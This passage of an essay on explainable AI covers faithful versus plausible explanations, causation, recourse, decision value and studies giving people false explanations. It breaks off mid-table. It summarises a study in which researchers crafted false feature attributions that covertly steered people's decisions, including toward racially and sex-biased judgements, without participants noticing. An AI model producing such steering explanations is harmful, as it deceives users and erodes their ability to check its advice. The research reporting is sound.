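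Meske and colleagues also want explanations to make sense to their users, and they distinguish five criteria. The table applies these to the X-ray example, in which the patient's doctor reads, "The shadow in the left lung raised the score. Shadows like this are typical of pneumonia."

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the user? | Yes |
| Fidelity | Does it match the model? | No, the mark raised the score |
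| Truthfulness | Are its claims about the world correct? | Yes, the shadow is there |
| Domain validity | Does it fit accepted medical knowledge? | Yes |
| Actionability | Does it support a responsible decision? | No, it hides the best reason to doubt the score |

According to Meske and colleagues, plausibility cannot make up for a failure of fidelity, truthfulness or domain validity. An explanation may describe the model in less detail as long as it makes clear that it is approximate, but it may never give reasons that played no part in the model's decision. When more is at stake, developers may leave out less and must check explanations more strictly.

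### When to aim for plausibility

Developers can safely use people's reactions to choose the wording and format of a faithful explanation. A caption about the scanner's mark is better than an unexplained patch of colour, and a doctor is the right person to judge whether the caption is clear.

An explanation may also leave out the model. For example, a hospital could tell a trainee why guidelines recommend admitting patients with low blood oxygen. Meske and colleagues would then test whether the explanation is faithful to the guidelines. The hospital must not present this explanation as the reason for the model's score.

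*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts using convincing explanations to communicate a possible reason or generate hypotheses, but warns that "plausibility is not source tracking". Experimenters who secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices found that people, too, can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

Plausibility conflicts with truth when it determines which reasons the reader gets. In a study that Jin and colleagues cite, 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners chose an explanation method because its explanations were plausible. A hospital that did the same would probably reject the heat map that highlights the scanner's mark. The hospital should instead discard the unfaithful methods first, then ask doctors which of the rest is clearest. If the doctors understand a faithful explanation and still think the reason is absurd,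 the hospital should fix the model.

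## Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model may still be false about the world

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a disease accurately, every explanation of its predictions is faithful, and the doctors find the explanations sensible. Oh and Jin argue that even if the model and the explanation were both perfect, the model's heavy reliance on one blood test would not show that whatever the test measures helps to cause the disease.

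### Two checks that leave out the cause

Oh and Jin describe the situation as a chain:

*f* ← *h*∗ ← *g*∗

Here *f* is the phenomenon, such as the true relationship between patients' measurements and their illness. Developers train the model *h*∗ to approximate *f*. An explanation method *E* produces the explanation *g*∗ = *E*(*h*∗), which approximates the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates.

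Researchers test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. But a causal claim is about how *f* works, including what would happen if someone changed one of the measurements. Neither test uses that information, so a higher score on either one does not provide it.

Oh and Jin add that the two checks support different kinds of statement. A faithful explanation describes a piece of software, and a good record of predictions gives people a reason to believe the next prediction. A claim about patients' bodies, such as "This protein causes the disease", needs separate evidence.

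### The same model for two different diseases

Suppose the hospital follows 1,000 patients for a year. At the start, 400 of them have a high blood level of a protein I will call the marker.

This marker is the model's only input. Of the 400 patients who have it, 240 develop the disease, compared with 60 of the other 600. The model therefore predicts a risk of 60% with the marker and 10% without it, and no model could do better with that input. The average risk is 30%, so SHAP attributes +30 percentage points to the marker for a patient who has it, which is perfectly faithful to the model.

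Two causal structures would produce these numbers. In one, the protein damages an organ and raises the risk of disease from 10% to 60%.

In the other, the protein is harmless and 500 of the patients have an infection that nobody has tested for. The infection raises the protein level in 80% of them and causes the disease in 60%, whether or not their protein level is high. Patients without the infection have neither a high protein level nor the disease. So 400 infected patients have a high protein level, and 240 of them fall ill. The other 100 infected patients don't have a high protein level, and 60 of them fall ill.

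Now suppose the hospital has a drug that brings the protein down to a normal level.

| | Protein causes the disease | Infection causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, of the 400 with the marker | 240 | 240 |
| Ill, of the 600 without it | 60 | 60 |
| Predicted risk with the marker | 60% | 60% |
| Attribution for the marker | +30 points | +30 points |
| Ill, of the 400, if all take the drug | 40 | 240 |

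The drug prevents 200 cases if the protein causes the disease and none if the infection does. Either way, the model's prediction for the treated patients drops to 10%. If the infection is the cause, their real risk is still 60%. In that case, the model was as accurate as possible before anyone acted on its explanation, but its new predictions are too low, and a hospital that trusted them might stop monitoring these patients.

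Following more patients would not help, because the rates would still be 60% and 10% with a million patients. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that a causal diagram can fit the statistical relationships in the data without matching the system's true causal structure.

### What testing at more hospitals can find

Testing a model elsewhere does reveal some false impressions. Oh and Jin discuss neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect Covid from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers labeling the left or right side of the image. The maps described the networks accurately, since swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked them differently. At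 new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Such tests would miss other false impressions. Suppose staff everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on the patient's position and one that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions at every hospital. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but no such patient turns up by chance. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Oh and Jin offer positioning only as a potential example, but the reasoning applies to any feature that always accompanies the real one.

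The paper's last case is a model that matches the phenomenon on every input. Two such models could work differently inside, with only one of them working as the phenomenon does. A scientist who happened to have that model would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because her evidence would have been just as good with the other model.

Most decisions do not require that much knowledge. If a model correctly predicted the result of every available option, a doctor could choose the best treatment without knowing how the disease works. But checking those predictions would require treating patients, because records of untreated patients would not be enough.

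### When accurate prediction is enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can explain how the process works. The philosopher Juan Durán has applied this view to algorithms. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Durán looks for signs of reliability in how developers design and maintain an algorithm, how experts assess it and whether scientific communities accept it.

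Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. To support the diagnosis, the neuroradiologist points to protein deposits in one region, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters thinks these are arguably strong reasons to accept the diagnosis, although they do not explain how Alzheimer's develops.

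Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist view for predictions. A hospital choosing which patients to invite for monthly check-ups can rely on the 60% and 10% predictions whether the protein or the infection is the cause. But the predictions must stay accurate after the hospital acts on them. The low pneumonia risk scores for asthmatic patients were accurate only while those patients kept getting intensive care.

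Philosophers have long argued that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains their success in making predictions. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) make the bolder claim that a version of this argument applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Success on many varied cases is some evidence that a model has captured something real, because it rules out rivals that would have failed on some of them. But it is not evidence for one rival over another when both predict the same results, as the protein and infection accounts do.

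### Explanations as hypotheses

A faithful explanation may suggest a cause even if it cannot establish one. Oh and Jin borrow Sullivan's distinction between a *how-actually* explanation, which identifies what really causes something, and a *how-possibly* explanation, which identifies what might cause it. On their view, reliability and faithfulness never justify a how-actually explanation by themselves. A how-possibly explanation also needs some outside support, because the model uses real causes and quirks of the data in the same way. Doctors dismiss the markers on an X-ray, for example, because they already know that these cannot cause an infection. Oh and Jin allow that, with such support, an explanation can add to people's objectual understanding of a disease.

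*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, an earlier paper by Oh, is more optimistic about what this can achieve. Its main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on two other cell types and on nerve structures. Explanations of the models also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, which are clusters of hormone-making cells. The islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after the team adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. One hypothesis is that chemical signals from the fat cells impair the islets.

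The measurements showed that the pattern exists in the tissue, not just in the model. But diabetes might bring fat cells closer to the islets instead, or something else might cause both. Researchers could test the hypothesis by exposing healthy islets to fat cells and seeing whether the islets work less well.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. The protein model fits this description because it predicts the risks correctly without identifying their cause.

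### Which decisions need which kind of truth

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argue in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that *recourse*, meaning advice on how to reverse a decision, must be true to the process the model predicts, whereas an explanation for contesting the decision must be true to the model. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) makes a similar distinction between recourse and auditing a model.

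In one of König and colleagues' examples, a model estimates whether hospital visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. Taking cough drops might get an infected visitor admitted by suppressing a symptom the model uses, but it would not cure the infection.

| Decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Whether to trust the X-ray model at a new hospital | The model relies on the features in the explanation |
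| How to repair the model | The same |
| Whether to contest a refusal | The stated reason really moved the model |
| Whom to invite for check-ups | The predictions are accurate |
| Whether to prescribe the drug | The drug reduces the disease |
| What a refused applicant should change | The change wins approval and, if the advice is to last, makes repayment more likely |

### Advice that improves only the score

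Lending shows that one of the last two conditions in the table can hold without the other. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that delivered goods before customers paid. Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. A model that combined this with other simple details, such as the type of device and the time of day, predicted defaults slightly better than a credit bureau's score (AUC 0.696, against 0.683).

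Suppose a lender's model uses this pattern and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, the shop's limit. An applicant types her name in lower case, and the model puts her risk at 12%. With capital letters, it would have been 6%. "You would have got the loan if you had used capital letters" is a true statement about the model. She applies again with capitals and gets the loan, but her actual risk of default is still 12%, because her income and debts haven't changed.

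Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the similar example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Their equations keep the two effects of an action *a* apart:

change in the score = *w* · Δ*x*(*a*)

change in the real outcome = Δ*y*(*a*)

Here *w* contains the model's weights, Δ*x* is the change in the applicant's features and Δ*y* is the change in the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as the ability to repay. Changing the use of capital letters improves the score, but Δ*y* is zero. Paying off a debt could improve both the score and the ability to repay.

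An applicant who only wants the money may not care about the difference, at least until she struggles to repay. But *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advice can also stop working. Suppose 100 otherwise similar applicants have always used capitals and 300 more switch because of the lender's advice. The lender can expect 6 defaults from the original 100 and 36 from those who switched, or 42 in 400 (10.5%). A model retrained on these results would therefore refuse them all, including the 100 who were good risks from the start. König, Fokkema and colleagues recommend advising people to change only things that cause the outcome.

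The 2022 paper tested this approach on simulated people, for whom the researchers knew what caused what. When the researchers used a model to assess programmers' skill, standard methods produced only advice to improve applicants' profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for example by adding contributions. Almost none of the applicants who followed this advice became qualified. The causal method produced advice to get a degree or gain experience, which took more effort but did make applicants qualified. However, the causal method needs a correct account of the causes, which König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup acknowledge is rarely available in practice.

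### Evidence that would close the gap

A randomised trial would be enough to show whether the protein causes the disease. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to 200 of the 400 patients with the marker, chosen at random. If the protein causes the disease, about 20 of the treated patients and 120 of the untreated ones will fall ill. If the infection causes both the protein and the disease, about 120 patients in each group will fall ill. A successful trial would justify prescribing the drug even if nobody knew how the protein causes the disease.

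Testing everyone for the infection would also help. Among infected patients, the disease would be equally common with and without the marker, which would suggest that the protein is harmless. But someone has to suspect an infection before they can test for it.

Some methods try to infer causes from patterns in existing data, and they usually assume that causal effects do not cancel out. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* describes a case where one variable affects another in two equal and opposite ways, so the data show no connection between the two variables. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation can mislead researchers who have limited data.

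Evidence can also come from established theory or from similar systems that scientists already understand. Developers sometimes build such knowledge into a model by allowing only certain causal structures. A faithful explanation of that model may then describe the real causes correctly. But as Oh and Jin point out, the explanation is not evidence for the structure, because the developers put it there. A doctor deciding whether to believe the structure needs to know what evidence the developers had for it.

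## What a true explanation adds to a decision

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient rarely has time to find out what causes the disease. An explanation of an AI system's advice helps her only if it leads to better choices. Economists and statisticians measure this kind of help as the *value of information*. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s how to rank sources of information. According to *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), Howard, Raiffa and Schlaifer later defined the value of a source as the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it.

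In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) apply this definition to explanations of AI. They object that researchers often develop explanation methods without specifying which decision the explanations are meant to improve.

### Putting a number on information

A decision in their framework has four ingredients:

- the *states*, which are the facts that matter but that the person does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease;
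- the *actions* the person can choose from;
- a *payoff* *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* when the state is *s*;
- a *signal* *V*, which is whatever the person sees before choosing, such as the patient's record, the model's prediction or an explanation.

Without a signal, the best a person can do is to pick the action with the highest expected payoff and take it every time. With a signal, they can pick the best action for each value *v* that they might see. With E for the expected value, this gives

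*R*(nothing) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of (max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v*])

value of *V* = *R*(*V*) − *R*(nothing)

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy. The payoff is 0 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, −100 for a biopsy on one who does not, and −10 for no biopsy. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only if the patient's chance of having the disease is above 90%.

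Suppose half of the patients have the disease. Without a signal, the doctor should biopsy nobody, for a payoff of −10 per patient. Suppose a blood test then flags 40 patients in every 100, and 38 of those 40 have the disease. A biopsy on a flagged patient has an expected payoff of −5, so the doctor should biopsy only those 40. The average payoff rises to −8, so the test is worth 2 points per patient.

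If only 32 of the 40 flagged patients had the disease, doing a biopsy on them would have an expected payoff of −20. The doctor should then biopsy nobody, as before, so the test would have no value for the decision. It would still be informative, since a flag would raise the chance of disease from 50% to 80%. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) states the general rule that new information has decision value only if it makes some other action better than the one the person would have taken anyway. A true explanation can likewise be useless for a decision because it doesn't make a different action better.

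### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Let *X* be the patient's record, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* an explanation that a program computes from the two. Hullman and colleagues prove, in what the 2026 revision of their paper calls Proposition 1, that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An ideal reasoner who has the record and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The proof uses a theorem of Blackwell's about *garbling*. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce the first from the second, perhaps adding random noise, without looking at the facts again. A blurred photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the first source is a garbling of the second exactly when everyone does at least as well with the second, whatever decision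 they face and whatever they believed beforehand.

Anyone with the record and the prediction can run the program to get the explanation, and anyone with all three can discard the explanation. Each set of information is therefore a garbling of the other, which proves that neither can support better decisions than the other. This holds even if the program uses random numbers, as LIME does, because those numbers contain no information about the patient.

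By the same argument, the ideal reasoner doesn't need the prediction either, because the model computed it from the record. A real doctor is far from this ideal. Hullman and colleagues assume the reasoner already knows how every possible signal relates to every state. For the pneumonia data, this would mean knowing the true risk for each of trillions of possible patients.

The value of an explanation therefore has to come from helping limited people use the information they already have. A doctor who skims a long record takes it in only roughly, and she may find a list of the three measurements that moved the score easier to use. Another doctor may know the risks well but be too tired or rushed to choose the best action every time. An explanation could help him judge whether the prediction is right by letting him compare the grounds for it with his own medical knowledge. But someone who knows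 nothing about the disease or the model has no basis for judging those grounds. Hullman and colleagues conclude that such a person needs a direct statement about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Before developers test an explanation on people, they can estimate how much it could improve decisions. In another of the paper's examples, an estate agent predicts the sale price of a house. Knowing the year it was built, the number of bedrooms and the building material lowers an ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points. If the reasoner also knows the agent's estimate, these features lower the error by only 9 points, so the estimate already contains much of the information in them. Developers still need an experiment to find out whether an explanation helps the agent use the rest, and some explanations make people's decisions worse.

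Proposition 1 does not apply when the explanation contains information the reader did not have. If the doctor hasn't seen the latest blood test, "Her oxygen is dangerously low" tells the doctor something new. So does an explanation that quotes a medical article the doctor hasn't read.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose an AI system gives a doctor 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 80 of them are right. Each comes with an explanation that gives one reason. The doctor can tell whether the reason is relevant, such as a shadow on the lung, or irrelevant, such as the scanner's mark in the corner of an X-ray. She follows the recommendation if the reason is relevant and reverses it if not.

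Faithful explanations give an irrelevant reason in 15 of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong and in 8 of the 80 it gets right. The doctor corrects the 15 mistakes but wrongly rejects the 8 good recommendations, so she makes 80 + 15 − 8 = 87 correct decisions. The explanations therefore add 7 correct decisions per hundred. The table compares them with three unfaithful alternatives.

| Explanations | Irrelevant ground, AI wrong | Irrelevant ground, AI right | Correct decisions |
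|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 87 |
| Always sensible | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Irrelevant at random, 20% of the time | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68 |
| Inverted, taken at face value | 5 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 13 |
| Inverted, and the doctor knows it | 5 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 87 |

Explanations that always look sensible neither help nor hurt the doctor. The random explanations would also have no effect if she ignored them, but she takes them seriously and makes 12 fewer correct decisions than she would without them.

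The inverted explanations show a relevant ground whenever the faithful ones show an irrelevant one, and vice versa, so they are false in all 100 cases. A doctor who believes them does far worse than a coin flip, but one who knows they are inverted can swap the labels and recover the faithful explanations exactly. Because each set can be recovered from the other, Blackwell's theorem implies that both have the same value to an ideal reasoner in every decision.

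An explanation gets its value from the information it carries, so its truth adds nothing for a reader who knows how to decode it. But real readers need truth because they take statements literally and have little chance to learn how each source goes wrong. To discover that an AI system's explanations were inverted, a doctor would have to find out how her patients fared, which can take months. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The pattern could also change with the next software update, and a hospital that used five systems might have to learn a different pattern for each. If the explanations are faithful, the doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge the system's reasons.

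### A true explanation that makes decisions worse

Even with faithful explanations, a doctor who follows this rule can make worse decisions than she would by accepting every recommendation. Suppose the developers improve the system until it makes only 20 mistakes in 400 recommendations. As before, it relies on irrelevant grounds in three quarters of the wrong cases and a tenth of the right ones, so in 15 wrong cases and 38 right ones. If the doctor reverses all 53, she makes 380 + 15 − 38 = 357 correct decisions, compared with 380 if she had followed every recommendation.

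Every explanation in this example is true. One that cites an irrelevant ground is a warning, because it raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 28%, but that is still too low to justify reversing the advice. If the doctor can only follow or reverse the advice, she should follow it whatever the explanation, so the explanations have no value.

The explanations could become valuable again if she had a third option, which is to ask for a second opinion that is always right. If she did this in the 53 suspicious cases, she would make 395 correct decisions. The explanations would then be worth having if preventing 15 mistakes is worth getting 53 second opinions.

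### False explanations that make decisions better

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) created explanations that improved people's decisions without describing the AI model. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI recommendation and a feature attribution.

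The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to such attributions. They then adjusted a set of random numbers until the network predicted that a reader would make the decision the researchers wanted. They never looked inside the AI model, and required only that the sum of the numbers support its recommendation.

In one experiment, the target decision was the answer from a method that combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgement. In three of the four tasks, participants who saw the altered attributions made more accurate decisions than those who saw SHAP or LIME explanations. The exception was the toxic text task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

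These attributions were false about the model, but they carried information. Li and Yin had an estimate that was generally better than the AI's recommendation, and they hid it in the attributions. They did not compare this approach with showing people the estimate openly.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the same technique to push people towards judging that men had high incomes and women low ones, or that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In both tasks, decisions became less fair on at least one measure. In neither experiment did participants rate the altered explanations as significantly less transparent or useful than the real ones. False explanations could help participants because they trusted them, but that trust also left them just as open to harmful ones.

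In the 2023 blog post about von Luxburg's talk, Jessica Hullman accepts that even meaningless explanations would have some value if they led to better decisions, but she calls this "shaky footing" for a research programme. Li and Yin's results suggest one reason. Designing a false explanation that helps people requires knowing the right answer, or at least a better one than the AI's, and readers cannot check whether the designer is acting in their interest.

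### Explanations that let people check the advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. Fok and Weld want the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

Their main example is a maze. The AI system's answer is that there is a way through, and its explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path takes a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science have this structure. It may take an enormous search to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring is quick.

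If people can check every answer, even a poor AI system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. The person accepts the system's right answers and solves the other 90% of the problems alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from published studies. In 5 of them, the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's advice, and all 5 produced complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow this, and 21 failed to produce complementary performance. In the remaining 3, people achieved it with the explanations, but also with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The 5 tests that allowed verification also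 all used mazes or question answering, where the right answer is unusually clear-cut.

Most explanations in the list show which features influenced the model. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help. The AI may give bad advice on credible grounds, as in the 5 wrong cases where the doctor saw a relevant ground. It may also give good advice on bad grounds, as in the 8 right cases where she saw an irrelevant one. Even if she avoids rejecting the advice in those 8 cases, she still has to work out the answer from scratch.

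Reversing all 23 recommendations with irrelevant grounds was the best policy available to the doctor, because 15 of them were wrong. Many researchers would still say that she under-relied on the AI in the other 8 cases, because she rejected advice that turned out to be right. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would, whether or not its advice turns out to be right.

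### The reply to the verifiability thesis

Hullman and colleagues reply that only people with no relevant knowledge need an explanation to verify the advice. Others can benefit if it connects with something they already know. The 100 recommendations support this reply, because a doctor who knows that a scanner's mark has nothing to do with pneumonia can use the mark to make 7 more correct decisions, even though it does not prove that a diagnosis is wrong.

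The two positions are closer than they look. Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum and accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, for example by highlighting something outside the lungs in a scan for lung cancer. The maze also fits Proposition 1, since an ideal reasoner would immediately see the way through without the line. The two positions still differ on how often explanations help without allowing people to verify the advice. The reply shows that this can happen, but the list of studies suggests that it is rare.

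Checking an explanation does not always show whether the AI's answer is right. If the line an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way through. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect people would do well if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. People could compare the lengths of the three lines, but they could not easily tell whether a shorter path existed, so they would still have to trust the AI about that.

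At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the thesis in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. It was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, while a majority vote of people working without it was right on 71.3%. Leaving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

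The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance. When people saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Seeing only search results and quotations improved their judgements where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. This fits the thesis, because people can check a quotation against the sentence. But the quotations also gave them information from outside the sentence, so the result does not show what an explanation of the model alone would do. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the forms of help that pushed them hardest towards an answer became harmful.

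Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a similar change. A system would give evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Miller's reason is that people often ignore explanations of a recommendation, or become overconfident after reading them.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often people catch the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Suppose the doctor would get 70 of the 100 cases right without any AI, including 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. If she starts to follow every recommendation, her score rises to 80, but she no longer catches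 any of the AI's mistakes, even if the hospital employs her to do so.

### Is faithfulness necessary?

A line drawn through a maze can help a person check an AI's answer even if the AI found that answer another way. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single, isolated decision. They compare this with people who solve a problem by intuition and then build a careful argument for the answer. Others can check whether the argument is sound even though it doesn't describe how those people found the answer. The line still has to be true of the maze, so it must not cross a wall.

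Hullman and colleagues go further, writing that nothing guarantees that faithfulness is necessary or sufficient for people to understand or use predictions better. They cite Páez, who supports only the point about sufficiency. Páez argues that an explanation must also be comprehensible to its users, and that their decision to trust a model depends on their goals and how much risk they will accept. But Páez still wants stand-in models to be as faithful as possible, and objects to treating a model that nobody understands as an oracle.

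The calculations in this section show more clearly than the citation does that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help. The doctor who knows that her explanations are inverted makes 87 correct decisions, although none of the explanations is faithful. The doctor with 400 recommendations gets only faithful explanations and does worse by acting on them.

Both doctors are deciding about a patient, but Hullman and colleagues also describe an auditor who has to identify which bias in the training data made a language model behave badly. Here the unknown state is a fact about the model and its training, so an explanation that misdescribes the model will mislead an auditor who takes it literally.

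Proposition 1 does not cover every audit, either. Take the two programs that look for words A and B in opposite orders but always give the same score. An auditor who has only the inputs and outputs can't work out a faithful explanation, however well she reasons, because the explanation depends on which program produced the scores. If she has to repair the program, a faithful explanation could change what she does, so it can have value even for an ideal reasoner.

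## Experiments in which people were given false explanations

The calculations about doctors were based on the assumption that a reader reacts to explanations in a fixed way, for example by reversing every recommendation whose explanation gives an irrelevant reason. Real readers may overlook a false explanation, believe it, or notice the fault and reject good advice because of it. Researchers can find out which of these people do by giving them explanations with known faults.

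Experiments with false explanations measure different things depending on whether the AI's advice is right. If the advice is always right, people can make mistakes only by rejecting it. If the advice is wrong, the danger is that a persuasive explanation will make people accept it. It also matters whether the explanation misstates facts about the world, misdescribes how the model works, or contradicts the advice it comes with, though researchers often call all three "incorrect".

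Few studies have given people incorrect explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 earlier experiments on AI advice that used correct explanations and only 5 that used incorrect ones.

### Right advice with a false explanation

Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three styles that are easy to confuse: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then twelve in one of four conditions, then six more alone. One group had no help throughout. The other three saw, respectively, an AI's answer by itself, with a true explanation, or with a false one. The answers and explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers made sure that every answer was right.

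The false explanations cited features that were visible in the photograph but did not belong to the style the AI had named. For example, the AI might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but cite features of another style as evidence. The explanations were false about architectural styles, but they don't reveal GPT-4o's real reasons, because the researchers had instructed it to write explanations that did not match its answers. Participants could open a sheet listing the true characteristics of each style at any time.

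| Group (40 people each) | First six, alone | Next twelve | Last six, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and true explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and false explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

(The first column comes from subtracting each group's reported gain from its final score.)

Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 100% on the twelve photographs. People given false explanations went against it 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people given true ones. This 6.5-point difference amounts to less than one photograph in twelve, but it was statistically significant. The difference between false explanations and no explanation was only 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance. People given correct advice with a false explanation also did far better than people given no advice.

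The harm from false explanations may be even smaller than 6.5 points. Before the AI appeared, the group that later received true explanations scored almost 7 points higher than the group that later received false ones. The four groups' starting scores did not differ significantly, but a difference that large could account for part of the later gap, since people who know more about architecture have less reason to reject a right answer.

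Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, reported a large effect in a much smaller experiment. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. An imitation of the ChatGPT screen showed an answer and an explanation for each puzzle. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, the right answer was to discard the word "flowers" because the other words were all names of flowers. The screen showed that answer, but the explanation was that the other words were colours. This explanation was false about the puzzle, not about how a model worked, since no real model was involved.

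When the AI's answer was right, the students did significantly worse with misleading explanations than with good ones. A randomly chosen score from the cases with good explanations had about a 79% chance of being better than a randomly chosen score from the cases with misleading explanations.

The good and misleading explanations came with different puzzles. According to a parallel study by the same team, the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which makes this less of a problem than if they had been harder. The order of the puzzles is harder to rule out as a cause. The researchers put nine right answers at the beginning to build trust, so students may have become warier once wrong answers appeared.

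Cabitza and colleagues found no significant difference in the students' confidence between the two kinds of explanation, and concluded that the students did not realise they were being misled. But a student who believed the explanation about colours and followed the advice would have solved the puzzle. The mistakes came from students who rejected the right answer. Some of them may have spotted that the explanation was bad, inferred that the answer was bad too, and felt sure of their own wrong answer, which would fit the confidence ratings just as well.

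Misleading explanations harmed the students with the lowest scores more than those with the highest. This comparison used only the top and bottom quarters of the class, with five or six people in each.

### When the explanation contradicts the advice

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations of right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations. Their 136 participants came mainly from birdwatching and conservation forums and from an online panel. Each person tried to name the bird species in twelve photographs. After each attempt, they saw an AI's answer and an explanation, then answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each set were incorrect. A quiz divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

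About half of the participants saw explanations made of three photographs, the ones in the training data that the AI rated most similar to the bird in question. The researchers called an explanation correct if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named, and incorrect if at least two did not. In one case with an incorrect explanation, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

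"Incorrect" therefore means that the pictures contradict the advice, but they may still be faithful to the model. If the network's measurements place the warbler close to a bunting, the pictures show something true about the network. The pictures can even be right when the advice is wrong. The AI misidentified one Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three pictures showed Tennessee Warblers.

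The table covers the cases in which only the AI or only the person was right at first. It gives the percentage of these in which the person's final answer was right.

| Who had the right answer at first | Pictures match the advice | Pictures contradict the advice |
|---|---|---|
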